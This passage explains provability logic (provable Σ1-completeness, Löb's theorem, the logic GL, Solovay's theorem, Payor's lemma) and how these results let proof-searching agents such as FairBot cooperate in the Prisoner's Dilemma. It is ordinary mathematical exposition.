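The simplest formulas to consider are equations with one addition. PA has to prove

∀z (x + y = z → □(ẋ + ẏ = ż)),

and it does so by induction on y.

If y = 0 and x + 0 = z, then z = x. PA proves x + 0 = x, so it also proves □(ẋ + 0 = ẋ). Since z = x, this gives □(ẋ + 0 = ż).

Suppose that the claim holds for y and that x + Sy = z. Let w be x + y, so that z = Sw. The induction hypothesis, applied to w, gives □(ẋ + ẏ = ẇ). PA also proves the implication x + y = w → x + Sy = Sw, so it proves that this implication is provable with numerals in place of the variables. D2 then gives □(ẋ + Sẏ = Sẇ). Since S followed by the numeral of w is the numeral of z, this is the required statement about x, Sy and z. The claim must include the quantifier ∀z because the hypothesis is applied to w, while the conclusion is about z.

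In the proof of ordinary Σ1-completeness, a person outside PA calculates 6 + 3 by applying an axiom three times. Here, PA itself proves by induction that such a calculation exists for every y. In a nonstandard model, y may be nonstandard, and the model then contains a "calculation" of nonstandard length.

The proof for multiplication works the same way and uses the result for addition. Suppose x × Sy = z, and let w be x × y, so that w + x = z. The induction hypothesis gives □(ẋ × ẏ = ẇ), and the result for addition gives □(ẇ + ẋ = ż). PA proves that x × y = w and w + x = z imply x × Sy = z, so □(ẋ × Sẏ = ż) follows by D1 and D2.

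More complicated equations break up into simple ones. For instance, (x × x) + y = z is equivalent to ∃w (x × x = w ∧ w + y = z).

### Connectives and quantifiers

Isaacson leaves negation as an exercise. One way to handle it is to move every ¬ inwards until it is directly in front of an equation. For example, ¬(∀x ≤ y)ψ becomes (∃x ≤ y)¬ψ. Then, as in Kurahashi's proof, an inequation such as x ≠ y becomes the statement that one of the numbers is larger than the other, ∃z (x + Sz = y ∨ y + Sz = x). The remaining cases are ∧, ∨, bounded ∀ and ∃. In each case, the theorem already holds for the parts of the formula.

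For a conjunction, assume φ ∧ ψ. Applying the theorem to each part gives □φ and □ψ, with dots on any free variables. Since φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) is a law of logic, it is provable, and two uses of D2 give □(φ ∧ ψ). For a disjunction, whichever part holds is provable, so the disjunction is provable too.

For (∀x ≤ y)ψ(x), unfolding the quantifier into a list of cases is not possible, because y is a variable and the number of cases is not fixed. PA uses induction on y again:

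1. When y = 0, the formula is equivalent to ψ(0), and the theorem for ψ gives □ψ(0).
2. Suppose that PA has the result for y, and assume that ψ(x) holds for every x ≤ Sy. Then it holds for every x ≤ y, and the induction hypothesis gives □(∀x ≤ ẏ)ψ(x).
3. It also holds for Sy, so the theorem for ψ gives □ψ(Sẏ).
4. PA proves that these two statements together are equivalent to the one for Sy. By D1 and D2, □(∀x ≤ Sẏ)ψ(x) follows.

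For ∃x ψ(x), take any x for which ψ(x) holds. The theorem for ψ gives □ψ(ẋ). PA proves ψ(x) → ∃x ψ(x), so □ψ(ẋ) implies □∃x ψ(x). The conclusion no longer mentions x, so it follows merely from the existence of such a number:

∃x ψ(x) → □∃x ψ(x).

The argument for a bounded ∃ is the same, with x ≤ y as an extra condition. This completes the proof, since every Σ1 formula is equivalent to one built in these ways.

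D3 is the case in which σ is □φ. This is a Σ1 sentence whatever φ is, so PA proves □φ → □□φ.

For agents that are programs, "agent() = 1" is also a Σ1 sentence. PA therefore proves that if the agent outputs 1, then it is provable that the agent outputs 1. The proof doesn't require determining the agent's output, and the implication is a theorem even if the agent outputs 2. FairBot's cooperation with Y is equivalent to □Y(⌜FB⌝), so D1, D2 and D3 are enough to show that if FairBot cooperates with Y, then PA proves that it does.

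### Where the implication fails

The consistency statement Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence, and PA does not prove Con(PA) → □Con(PA). The implication is false. Con(PA) is true, but by the second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove it, so □Con(PA) is false.

The proof above breaks down at the unbounded ∀. Con(PA) means that no number y codes a proof of ⊥. For each y this can be checked, so PA can show that every single instance is provable:

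∀y □¬Prf(⌜⊥⌝, ẏ).

PA proves, without assuming its own consistency, that it proves ¬Prf(⌜⊥⌝, n) for every n. If PA is consistent, each instance is true and PA can prove it by calculation. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including these. But these infinitely many proofs do not combine into a single finite proof of ∀y ¬Prf(⌜⊥⌝, y). The induction for a bounded ∀ avoids this problem because it extends a single proof at each step and stops at the bound.

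Bailitis reports Halbach and Leigh's observation that the theorem must be restricted to certain sentences, because if PA proved φ → □φ for every sentence φ, it would prove its own inconsistency. The argument uses Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA also proved G → □G, then G would imply both □G and ¬□G, so PA would prove ¬G. By D1 it would then prove □¬G. It would also prove □G, which is equivalent to ¬G, and D2 would then give □⊥.

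The restriction matters for agents whose behaviour depends on the absence of a proof. "PA does not prove that the opponent cooperates" is the negation of a Σ1 sentence. If an agent defects because there is no such proof, PA may be unable to prove that the agent defects, as when FairBot plays against the program that always defects.

The converse implication □σ → σ, called reflection, is true for every sentence σ because PA is sound. PA cannot prove it in general, even for Σ1 sentences, since the instance □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, PA proves □σ → σ only when it proves σ. An argument inside PA can therefore go from "the agent takes this action" to "PA proves that the agent takes this action", but not, in general, in the other direction.

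### Kurahashi's results

Textbook proofs of provable Σ1-completeness are long. Kurahashi credits Wilfried Buchholz with an elegant shorter proof that needs only the versions of D1 and D2 with free variables, so it works for any formula that satisfies these two conditions. Kurahashi weakens the conditions to D1 and the rule that if PA proves φ(x) → ψ(x), then PA proves □φ(ẋ) → □ψ(ẋ).

This rule allows only one premise, so it does not combine □φ and □ψ into □(φ ∧ ψ), a step that the case for conjunction requires. Kurahashi avoids this step by treating a group of equations, such as z = x + y ∧ w = x × y, as a whole. He proves by induction on the complexity of its terms that if all the equations hold, then their conjunction is provable. He also needs no case for bounded quantifiers, because a theorem of Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam turns every Σ1 formula into one that has only ∃ quantifiers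 in front of a quantifier-free formula, and PA proves that the two are equivalent.

He also shows that D1, D2 and D3 do not imply provable Σ1-completeness. He gives a Σ1 formula □ that satisfies all three conditions, but for which σ → □σ is not provable for some Σ1 sentence σ. Löb's theorem still holds for this formula, because the theorem's proof needs only the three conditions.

A predicate can also satisfy provable Σ1-completeness without satisfying D2. Andrzej Mostowski's predicate is Prov(x) ∧ x ≠ ⌜⊥⌝, which means "x is provable and is not the sentence ⊥". Since PA is consistent, the extra clause excludes no theorem. This predicate satisfies D1 and provable Σ1-completeness, and therefore D3. But PA trivially proves that ⊥ is not provable in this sense. D2 fails because PA cannot rule out that φ and φ → ⊥ both satisfy the predicate, while ⊥ never does.

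It therefore matters which property an argument about agents uses. If the relevant actions are equivalent to statements of the form □φ, as FairBot's are, D3 is enough. If the argument starts from "this program outputs 1" and infers that this is provable, it uses provable Σ1-completeness. By Kurahashi's result, the three derivability conditions alone do not justify that step.

### Σ1-complete sets

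In computability theory, "Σ1-complete" has a different meaning and describes sets of numbers. A set is Σ1 if a program can list its members. A Σ1 set is Σ1-complete if every other Σ1 set reduces to it, meaning there is a computable function f such that n is in the other set exactly when f(n) is in the complete one. The set of programs that halt is the standard example.

The theorems of PA also form a Σ1-complete set. A program halts exactly when PA proves that it halts, so any method for deciding which sentences are theorems of PA would also solve the halting problem. This equivalence holds because PA is Σ1-complete as a theory, so it proves every true claim that a program halts, and Σ1-sound, so it proves no false ones.

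A theory can prove every true Σ1 sentence without having a Σ1-complete set of theorems, and vice versa. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the true Σ1 ones, but its set of theorems is decidable and so not Σ1-complete. Pure logic in the language of arithmetic, with no axioms about numbers, has a Σ1-complete set of theorems but does not prove the true Σ1 sentence ¬(0 = S0).

### Machine-checked proofs

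Published proofs of D3 often leave out details, and some contain mistakes. Isaacson believes that George Boolos's book *The Logic of Provability*, which spends 34 pages on the result, has a gap at a crucial point. Lawrence Paulson, who checked a proof by computer, called one step in Boolos's treatment "quite wrong", although Bailitis notes that Paulson meant this as a comment on how difficult the material is.

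In 2015 Paulson published proofs of both incompleteness theorems, including the derivability conditions, that were checked in Isabelle. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Following a proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski, he worked in a theory of finite sets as strong as PA, because codes for formulas are easier to define with sets than with numbers. Even so, it was very laborious to define the function that takes a value to the code of its numeral, which the dotted notation requires. Before Paulson, Natarajan Shankar had checked the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and John Harrison had later derived the second by assuming the derivability conditions.

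In 2024, Bailitis added Löb's theorem to Paulson's proof in just over 100 lines of code. Separately, in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), he extended the language of PA with symbols for operations on lists and proved D1 and D2 for a predicate in that language. He left D3 open and expected the work with numerals and substitution to be harder in arithmetic than in Paulson's set theory.

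Saitou and Noguchi have since proved both incompleteness theorems within arithmetic, using the proof assistant Lean 4. They date the first complete versions to 4 September 2024 and know of no earlier ones. Their version of the second theorem covers every consistent theory stronger than IΣ1 (PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas) whose set of axioms is suitably definable. These theories include PA, whose standard provability predicate satisfies D1, D2 and D3 in their development.

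To avoid writing long formal derivations inside arithmetic, they show that a sentence holds in every model of a theory and then apply Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that the theory proves the sentence. In April 2025 they completed a proof of Robert Solovay's theorem, which identifies the general laws of □ that PA proves.

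## Löb's theorem and the logic of provability

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. This limits what PA can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Löb's first version answered only Henkin's question, and he credits the general statement to the journal's referee in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955).

### The proof

Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → φ gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If PA proves □φ → φ, then it also proves every line of the following table.

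| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | logic, from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1, from 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2, from 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2, from 4 |
| **6** | **□ψ → □□ψ** | **D3, used only here** |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | logic, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | logic, from 1 and 9 |
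| 11 | □ψ | D1, from 10 |
| 12 | φ | logic, from 9 and 11 |

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which appears to prove any sentence. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then what S states holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. This proves that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb gives a version of this paradox at the end of his paper and remarks that it does not use the word "not".

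Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because PA can't in general infer φ from □φ without line 8 as an extra assumption. The paradox also twice uses the supposition that S is true, once to get the implication and once to get its antecedent. In Löb's proof, □ψ gives a proof of the implication □ψ → φ, but using that implication inside □ also requires a proof of □ψ, which line 6 provides.

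Löb's theorem requires both D2 and D3. It fails for the Rosser predicates that satisfy D2 but not D3, and for Mostowski's predicate, which satisfies D3 but not D2. In both cases, PA proves □⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥.

### Why the result is surprising

If PA proves φ, it trivially proves □φ → φ, because an implication follows from its conclusion. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. Yet □φ → φ looks much weaker than φ. It is true for every φ, even a false one, and anyone who trusts PA will accept it without knowing anything about φ.

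PA can prove the statement "If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, even though the statement seems to be a harmless remark about PA's reliability.

The slightly stronger theory PA+1, which adds Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, proves □π → π for every Π1 sentence π, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The negation of π is a Σ1 sentence, so PA proves ¬π → □¬π. If π were provable but false, both π and ¬π would be provable, and PA would be inconsistent. PA therefore proves Con(PA) → (□π → π), so PA+1 proves □π → π.

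PA+1 does not prove reflection for every Σ1 sentence. If it proved □□⊥ → □⊥, then with Con(PA) it would also prove ¬□□⊥. But ¬□□⊥ expresses that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 does not prove.

Löb's theorem is also a method of proof. To show that PA proves φ, it is enough to derive φ in PA from the assumption □φ. This answers Henkin's question, because if PA proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

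### The internal form

Löb also showed that PA proves a version of the theorem about itself:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives this by applying the theorem to the formula itself. Call the whole implication θ. By Löb's theorem, it is enough for PA to prove □θ → θ:

1. Assume □θ and □(□φ → φ). The goal is □φ.
2. D3 turns the second assumption into □□(□φ → φ).
3. Since θ is the implication □(□φ → φ) → □φ, D2 combines □θ with step 2 and gives □□φ.
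4. D2 applied to □(□φ → φ) gives □□φ → □φ, and □φ follows.

An agent that reasons in PA can therefore use Löb's theorem when it works out what other agents are able to prove.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

If φ is ⊥, then □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, or Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, if PA proves Con(PA), it proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

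In this case ψ is Gödel's sentence G, because □G → ⊥ is ¬□G. Line 7 of the proof becomes □G → □⊥, which is equivalent to Con(PA) → ¬□G, so PA proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove G. PA also proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent, because G is equivalent to ¬□G and □⊥ implies □G.

The step from □G to □□G was in use long before Löb listed it as a condition. *On Two Models* (2012) recounts that John von Neumann used the same law in a letter to Gödel of 12 January 1931, which contained a short derivation of the second incompleteness theorem.

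With ⊥ for φ, the internal form of Löb's theorem becomes □Con(PA) → □⊥, or equivalently

Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA).

PA cannot prove Con(PA), but it can prove that its consistency would make Con(PA) unprovable.

If PA is consistent, then it doesn't prove of any sentence that the sentence is unprovable in PA, and PA itself proves this implication. For every sentence φ, □¬□φ implies □Con(PA) and therefore □⊥. The converse is trivial, so PA proves □¬□φ ↔ □⊥.

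### The logic GL

None of these derivations looked inside the formula Prov. They used only logic, the diagonal lemma and the laws of □. Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, is a formal system for such reasoning. Its formulas consist of variables p, q and so on, the constant ⊥, the usual connectives and □. It has three kinds of axioms:

- every propositional tautology
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A, known as Löb's axiom

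It also has two rules. Modus ponens derives B from A and A → B, and necessitation derives □A from A. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not give A → □A.

GL has no axiom corresponding to D3 because □A → □□A follows from the other axioms. Let B be A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, GL proves A → (□B → B). Necessitation and the second axiom then give □A → □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom, □A therefore implies □B, which implies □□A.

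GL belongs to modal logic, the study of operators such as "necessarily" and "it is known that". Logics of knowledge usually include □A → A, because what someone knows is true. Adding this axiom to GL while keeping necessitation makes the system inconsistent. For every A, the system then proves □A → A, □(□A → A) by necessitation, □A by Löb's axiom, and A by modus ponens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's axiom first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic.

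### Soundness and Solovay's theorem

A realisation translates GL into arithmetic by assigning a sentence of PA to each variable, keeping the connectives and replacing □ with the provability predicate. GL is sound for PA, meaning that if GL proves A, then PA proves every realisation of A. The distribution axiom becomes D2, necessitation becomes D1, and Löb's axiom becomes the internal form of Löb's theorem.

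Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, proved the converse, that if PA proves every realisation of A, then GL proves A. The condition must cover every realisation, because PA proves the realisation of p in which p stands for 0 = 0, but GL does not prove p.

*The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh, 1998) gives the full proof. It starts from Krister Segerberg's 1971 theorem that if GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of some finite tree of points, where □B holds at a point if B holds at every point above it. Solovay adds a new point below the root and defines a function h that starts there and can only move upwards. At each number x, h moves to a higher point w if x codes a PA-proof that h does not finally stop at w. Since the tree is finite, h must stop somewhere.

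In fact, h never moves. If it moved and finally stopped at w, PA would have proved the false statement that it does not stop at w, and PA proves nothing false. But PA cannot rule out any point of the tree as the place where h stops. Solovay takes each variable p to mean "h stops at one of the points where p holds". PA can then prove that if h stops at the root of the original tree, this realisation of A is false. PA cannot rule out that h stops there, so it does not prove the realisation.

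The definition of h refers to the point where h will stop, so it needs a form of the diagonal lemma. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) gives a proof that avoids this kind of self-reference.

Solovay's theorem also holds for theories other than PA. Japaridze and de Jongh explain that GL is the provability logic of a wide range of sound, sufficiently strong theories whose axioms a program can list. The same general laws of provability would apply if an agent searched for proofs in set theory instead of PA.

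Solovay also showed that a program can decide which formulas are theorems of GL, whereas no program can do this for PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the problem for GL is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows as a polynomial in the length of the formula, but no known method is fast for every formula.

### Fixed points

Self-referring sentences are fixed points. Gödel's sentence, for instance, is a solution of p ↔ ¬□p. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that GL can solve all such equations if p occurs only inside boxes. For every formula A(p) of this kind, there is a formula B that does not contain p, has only variables that occur in A(p), and satisfies

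GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B),

where ⊢ means "proves". There are algorithms for finding B. The table gives some examples, where ⊤ is any tautology.

| Equation | Solution | Meaning of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | p is provable (Henkin's sentence) |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | p is unprovable (Gödel's sentence) |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | p is refutable |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | ⊥ | p is not refutable |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q | if p is provable, then q (Löb's ψ) |

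By the last row, the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem is equivalent to □φ → φ, the assumption of the theorem.

The solution is also unique up to provable equivalence. Suppose p ↔ A(p) and q ↔ A(q) hold and are provable, and let D be p ↔ q. Since the variable occurs only inside boxes, □D implies that A(p) and A(q) are equivalent, and so that p and q are. The two suppositions therefore imply □D → D. Since the suppositions are provable, and provably so, □D → D is provable too. Löb's axiom then gives □D, and D follows from □D → D.

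Without the restriction to boxes, there may be more than one solution or none. For example, every sentence solves p ↔ p, and no sentence solves p ↔ ¬p.

Barasz and colleagues use the soundness of GL to carry uniqueness over to arithmetic. If PA proves that two of its sentences solve the same equation, it also proves that they are equivalent, however their self-reference is coded. Japaridze and de Jongh call the fixed-point theorem's significance negative in an important sense. Apart from exceptions such as Gödel's and Löb's sentences, this kind of propositional self-reference produces nothing essentially new, because the result is equivalent to a formula without self-reference.

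### Calculating what agents do

The logic of provability, GL, makes it possible to calculate the answers to questions about agents that refer to each other. A modal agent's action is determined by a GL formula about what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that when two modal agents meet, PA proves each agent's action equivalent to a GL formula with no variables.

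For example, suppose FairBot plays against an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. Let x mean that FairBot cooperates and y that the other agent cooperates. Their rules are

x ↔ □y and y ↔ □¬x.

Substituting the second rule into the first gives x ↔ □□¬x. The solution is □□⊥. Replacing x with □□⊥ on the right-hand side gives □□¬□□⊥, which reduces to □□⊥ because □¬□φ is equivalent to □⊥ for every φ. By the same equivalence, y is equivalent to □¬□□⊥ and therefore to □⊥.

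PA is sound, so □⊥ and □□⊥ are both false, and both agents defect. The second agent would have cooperated if it had found a proof that FairBot defects. FairBot does defect, but PA does not prove it.

The last step is to determine whether a formula is true. GL alone cannot always do this, since it proves neither □⊥ nor ¬□⊥. The logic S has all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A as axioms, and modus ponens is its only rule. By Solovay's second completeness theorem, S proves exactly those formulas whose realisations are all true. S is also decidable, so the actions of any two modal agents are computable.

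*A primer on provability logic* extends the fixed-point theorem to several equations at once. It also reports that a program that calculates what two modal agents do was efficient enough to check the examples in the paper by Barasz and colleagues, even though GL is PSPACE-complete.

Modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that the opponents always act the same way. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because its action depends on the text of its opponent's program.

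### What GL leaves out

GL has no quantifiers, so it cannot express a rule such as "cooperate if PA proves that the opponent never cooperates with an agent that defects against it". Barasz and colleagues list agents with such rules as an open problem. Adding quantifiers to GL removes the features that make it useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the straightforward quantified version lacks the fixed-point property. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no program can list all the quantified formulas whose realisations are all provable in PA, so no usable set of axioms captures them.

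GL also lacks the general form of provable Σ1-completeness. It proves □A → □□A but not p → □p, because p could stand for any sentence, including Con(PA). PA does prove p → □p when p stands for a Σ1 sentence such as "this program outputs 1", but GL has no way to mark p as Σ1.

According to *The Σ1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014), Albert Visser proved in 1981 that adding p → □p to GL for every variable p yields exactly the formulas that PA proves whenever all the variables stand for Σ1 sentences. The new axiom applies only to variables, because extending it to all formulas would make □⊥ derivable. If p is "the program outputs 1", an argument about the program can therefore use p → □p, but it can't use ¬p → □¬p without a separate reason, such as a proof that the program always halts.

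## FairBot against FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. When two FairBots meet, PA proves that each cooperates, so both do. The rule seems to lead to a deadlock, because each FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the other does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sees no starting point for a proof and calls it "deeply surprising" that one exists.

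The two rules alone allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If PA proves that both FairBots cooperate, both searches succeed and both cooperate. If PA has no proof that either cooperates, both searches fail and both defect. Löb's theorem shows that PA does prove mutual cooperation, so both FairBots cooperate.

### Two proofs of cooperation

Suppose the two players are exact copies, and let F be the sentence that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By FairBot's definition, PA proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F, so both players find the proof and cooperate.

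This argument treats both players' actions as the same sentence. Barasz and colleagues call that a "tidy logical accident" and give a second proof for two different implementations of FairBot. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves each line below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | the second FairBot's rule |
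| 2 | □B → A | the first FairBot's rule |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | D1 and D2 |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | logic, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, from 5 |

Line 4 comes from applying D1 and D2 to the logical laws (A ∧ B) → A and (A ∧ B) → B. Barasz and colleagues label it a tautology, but it depends on the provability predicate.

D3 is used only in the proof of Löb's theorem, which line 6 applies. The auxiliary sentence ψ in that proof is here equivalent to □ψ → (A ∧ B). If we assume in PA that ψ has a proof, we can infer by D3 that □ψ has one too. D2 then gives a proof of A ∧ B, so both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate. Without D3, we could still assume in PA that ψ has a proof, but we could not infer that a FairBot searching for proofs can use this fact.

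The same argument covers three or more FairBots if each cooperates when PA proves that all the others cooperate. Unlike CliqueBots, which need identical source code to cooperate, FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, because the argument depends only on their rules.

Vladimir Slepnev found this result before the paper appeared. In a 2010 post on the online forum LessWrong, he introduced a version of FairBot that searches for proofs up to a fixed length. Barasz and colleagues credit him with the cooperation theorem and reproduce, with his permission, the proof from his unpublished draft. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised such agents in the proof assistant Lean 4, with an automated system that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

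### Cooperation is Σ1 and defection is Π1

The statement that FairBot cooperates with a given opponent is equivalent to a sentence of the form □φ. It is therefore a Σ1 statement, so PA proves it if it is true. By D3, PA also proves that if FairBot cooperates, its cooperation is provable. Other agents that reason in PA can use this implication before they know what FairBot will do.

FairBot's defection is equivalent to the Π1 sentence ¬□φ, so PA, if consistent, never proves that FairBot defects against any opponent. DefectBot always defects, so FairBot's cooperation with it is equivalent to □⊥, and FairBot's defection against it is equivalent to Con(PA). PA+1 proves Con(PA), but PA does not.

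This difference explains why two FairBots cannot both defect. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to FairBot's "positive criterion for action": it cooperates when it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Suppose instead that two agents each defect if and only if PA proves that the other defects. Replacing A and B with ¬A and ¬B in the table above then gives a proof that both defect. Löb's theorem therefore does not always lead to cooperation, and the outcome depends on which action the agents take when they find a proof.

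### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

If FairBot cooperates with Y, PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. Since PA is sound, Y does cooperate, so no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent unexploitable.

Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense. If one player replaces FairBot with another program Y, the remaining FairBot cooperates only if Y does. Y's owner gets 2 again if both programs cooperate, and at most 1 if FairBot defects. FairBot is unexploitable, but it does not always earn as much as it could. For example, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2.

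A FairBot that searches for proofs in a consistent but unsound theory can end up cooperating with an opponent that defects. Suppose the theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), and the opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. PA is consistent, so the opponent defects. But the FairBot's theory has an axiom that PA proves a contradiction, so it proves that the opponent cooperates. The FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 0.

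Such an opponent can search for a contradiction forever without returning an answer. Consistency is enough if the opponent always halts. If its output is "defect", every theory that contains PA proves this by Σ1-completeness, so a consistent theory cannot also prove that the output is "cooperate". Patrick LaVictoire's online announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues requires only a consistent proof system and describes FairBot as a program with a fixed limit on proof length.

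### FairBots that use different theories

Mutual cooperation survives even when the two FairBots use theories that contradict each other. Let the first search for proofs in PA+1, whose extra axiom is Con(PA), and the second in PA + ¬Con(PA). Write □₁ and □₂ for provability in these two theories, and □ for provability in PA as before. The rules are now

A ↔ □₁B and B ↔ □₂A.

Both theories contain all of PA's axioms, so every PA proof is also a proof in each of them. PA can prove this, which gives □B → □₁B and □A → □₂A. With the rules, these imply □B → A and □A → B, the first two lines of the earlier table. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so PA proves A ∧ B. Both stronger theories therefore prove it too, and each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.

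The theories differ on Con(PA), but the proof of cooperation does not use it. Barasz and colleagues show more generally that FairBots cooperate if their theories share a core for which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove the required implications. This condition does not guarantee safety, since the opponent described above can still exploit the second FairBot.

### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, states it as follows, with ⊢ for "PA proves":

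If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof has six lines.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | logic, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, from 4 |
| 6 | x | logic, from 3 and 5 |

The proof does not use the step from □x to □□x, which Löb's proof takes from D3. It also does not use the diagonal lemma, since it needs no auxiliary sentence like ψ. Critch counts about eighteen lines for a cooperation proof that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

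For PA itself, the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. Line 4 shows that Payor's assumption implies □x → x, the assumption of Löb's theorem. Conversely, the internal form of Löb's theorem gives □(□x → x) → □x, so if PA proves □x → x, it also proves Payor's assumption.

If □ is instead a Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 but not D3, Payor's lemma still holds but Löb's theorem fails.

The difference also appears in the trees used to prove Solovay's theorem, where □ means "at every point above". Suppose □x → x holds everywhere but x is false at some point. Then □x is false there, so x is false at some higher point. The same argument applies at that point, so the sequence of higher points never ends, which is impossible only because the tree is finite.

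Under Payor's assumption, supposing that x is false at some point u leads to a contradiction in two steps, as a reader shows in a comment on Critch's post. If x is false at u, then □(□x → x) is false at u, so there is a point v above u where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a point w above v where x is false. But □x holds at v, so x must be true at w. This argument also works in infinite trees.

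### Agents suited to the lemma

Payor describes agents of this kind in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023). Let A and B now mean that two agents, called Alice and Bob, cooperate. Suppose that Bob is a FairBot, so B ↔ □A. Payor first lets Alice look for a proof that her cooperation implies Bob's:

A ↔ □(A → B).

To prove A → B, PA has to show that Alice cooperates only if she provably does, and this requires D3. Payor's second version puts □A in place of A:

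A ↔ □(□A → B).

Alice now cooperates if and only if PA proves that Bob would cooperate given a proof that she does. When Bob is FairBot, the implication □A → B is part of his rule, so PA proves it, and by D1 PA also proves □(□A → B). PA therefore proves A, then □A by D1, and finally B.

If Bob uses the new rule as well, B ↔ □(□B → A), the proof is only slightly longer:

1. B → (□A → B) is a law of logic, so D1 and D2 give □B → □(□A → B).
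2. By Alice's rule, this is □B → A.
3. D1 gives □(□B → A), which is Bob's condition for cooperating, so B follows.
4. D1 gives □B, and A follows from step 2.

When Alice works out what Bob will do, and his decision depends on whether he can prove that she cooperates, her rule is to suppose that he can. This avoids the regress because she does not have to reason about Bob's reasoning about her.

The supposition does not make Alice exploitable, though the proof of this uses D3. Let X be □A → B, so that A ↔ □X. If Alice cooperates, then □X holds, and D3 gives □□X, which is equivalent to □A. A second use of D3 gives □□A. By D2, □(□A → B) and □□A together give □B. So Alice cooperates only if PA proves that Bob does, and in that case Bob does cooperate if PA is sound.

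The converse also holds. By D1 and D2, □B implies □(□A → B), which implies A. PA therefore proves A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. In PA, Payor's agent is a FairBot with a different definition that makes cooperation easier to prove.

For groups, Critch lets E mean that every member cooperates, and each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E. Together, the members' rules imply □(□E → E) → E, so E follows by Payor's lemma. Members can use different theories that extend PA, in which case □ means that every member's theory proves the sentence, and □ still satisfies D1 and D2. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch calls a group trustworthy if □E → E holds, so each member cooperates if the group is verifiably trustworthy.

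Payor suggests that the members could instead agree on a shared process that does the checking. The process activates if it can prove that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate, and each member cooperates if the process provably activates. This simplifies the proof, but Payor warns that the arrangement is open to manipulation if the checking is unreliable.

A reader of Critch's post noticed that, under the group rule, a member that could prove ¬□E would cooperate for that reason alone, because □E → E is trivially true if E has no proof. If PA is consistent, this cannot happen, because PA does not prove ¬□E. But PA can sometimes prove that a sentence has no proof within a given length, so agents that search only for short proofs need a separate analysis.

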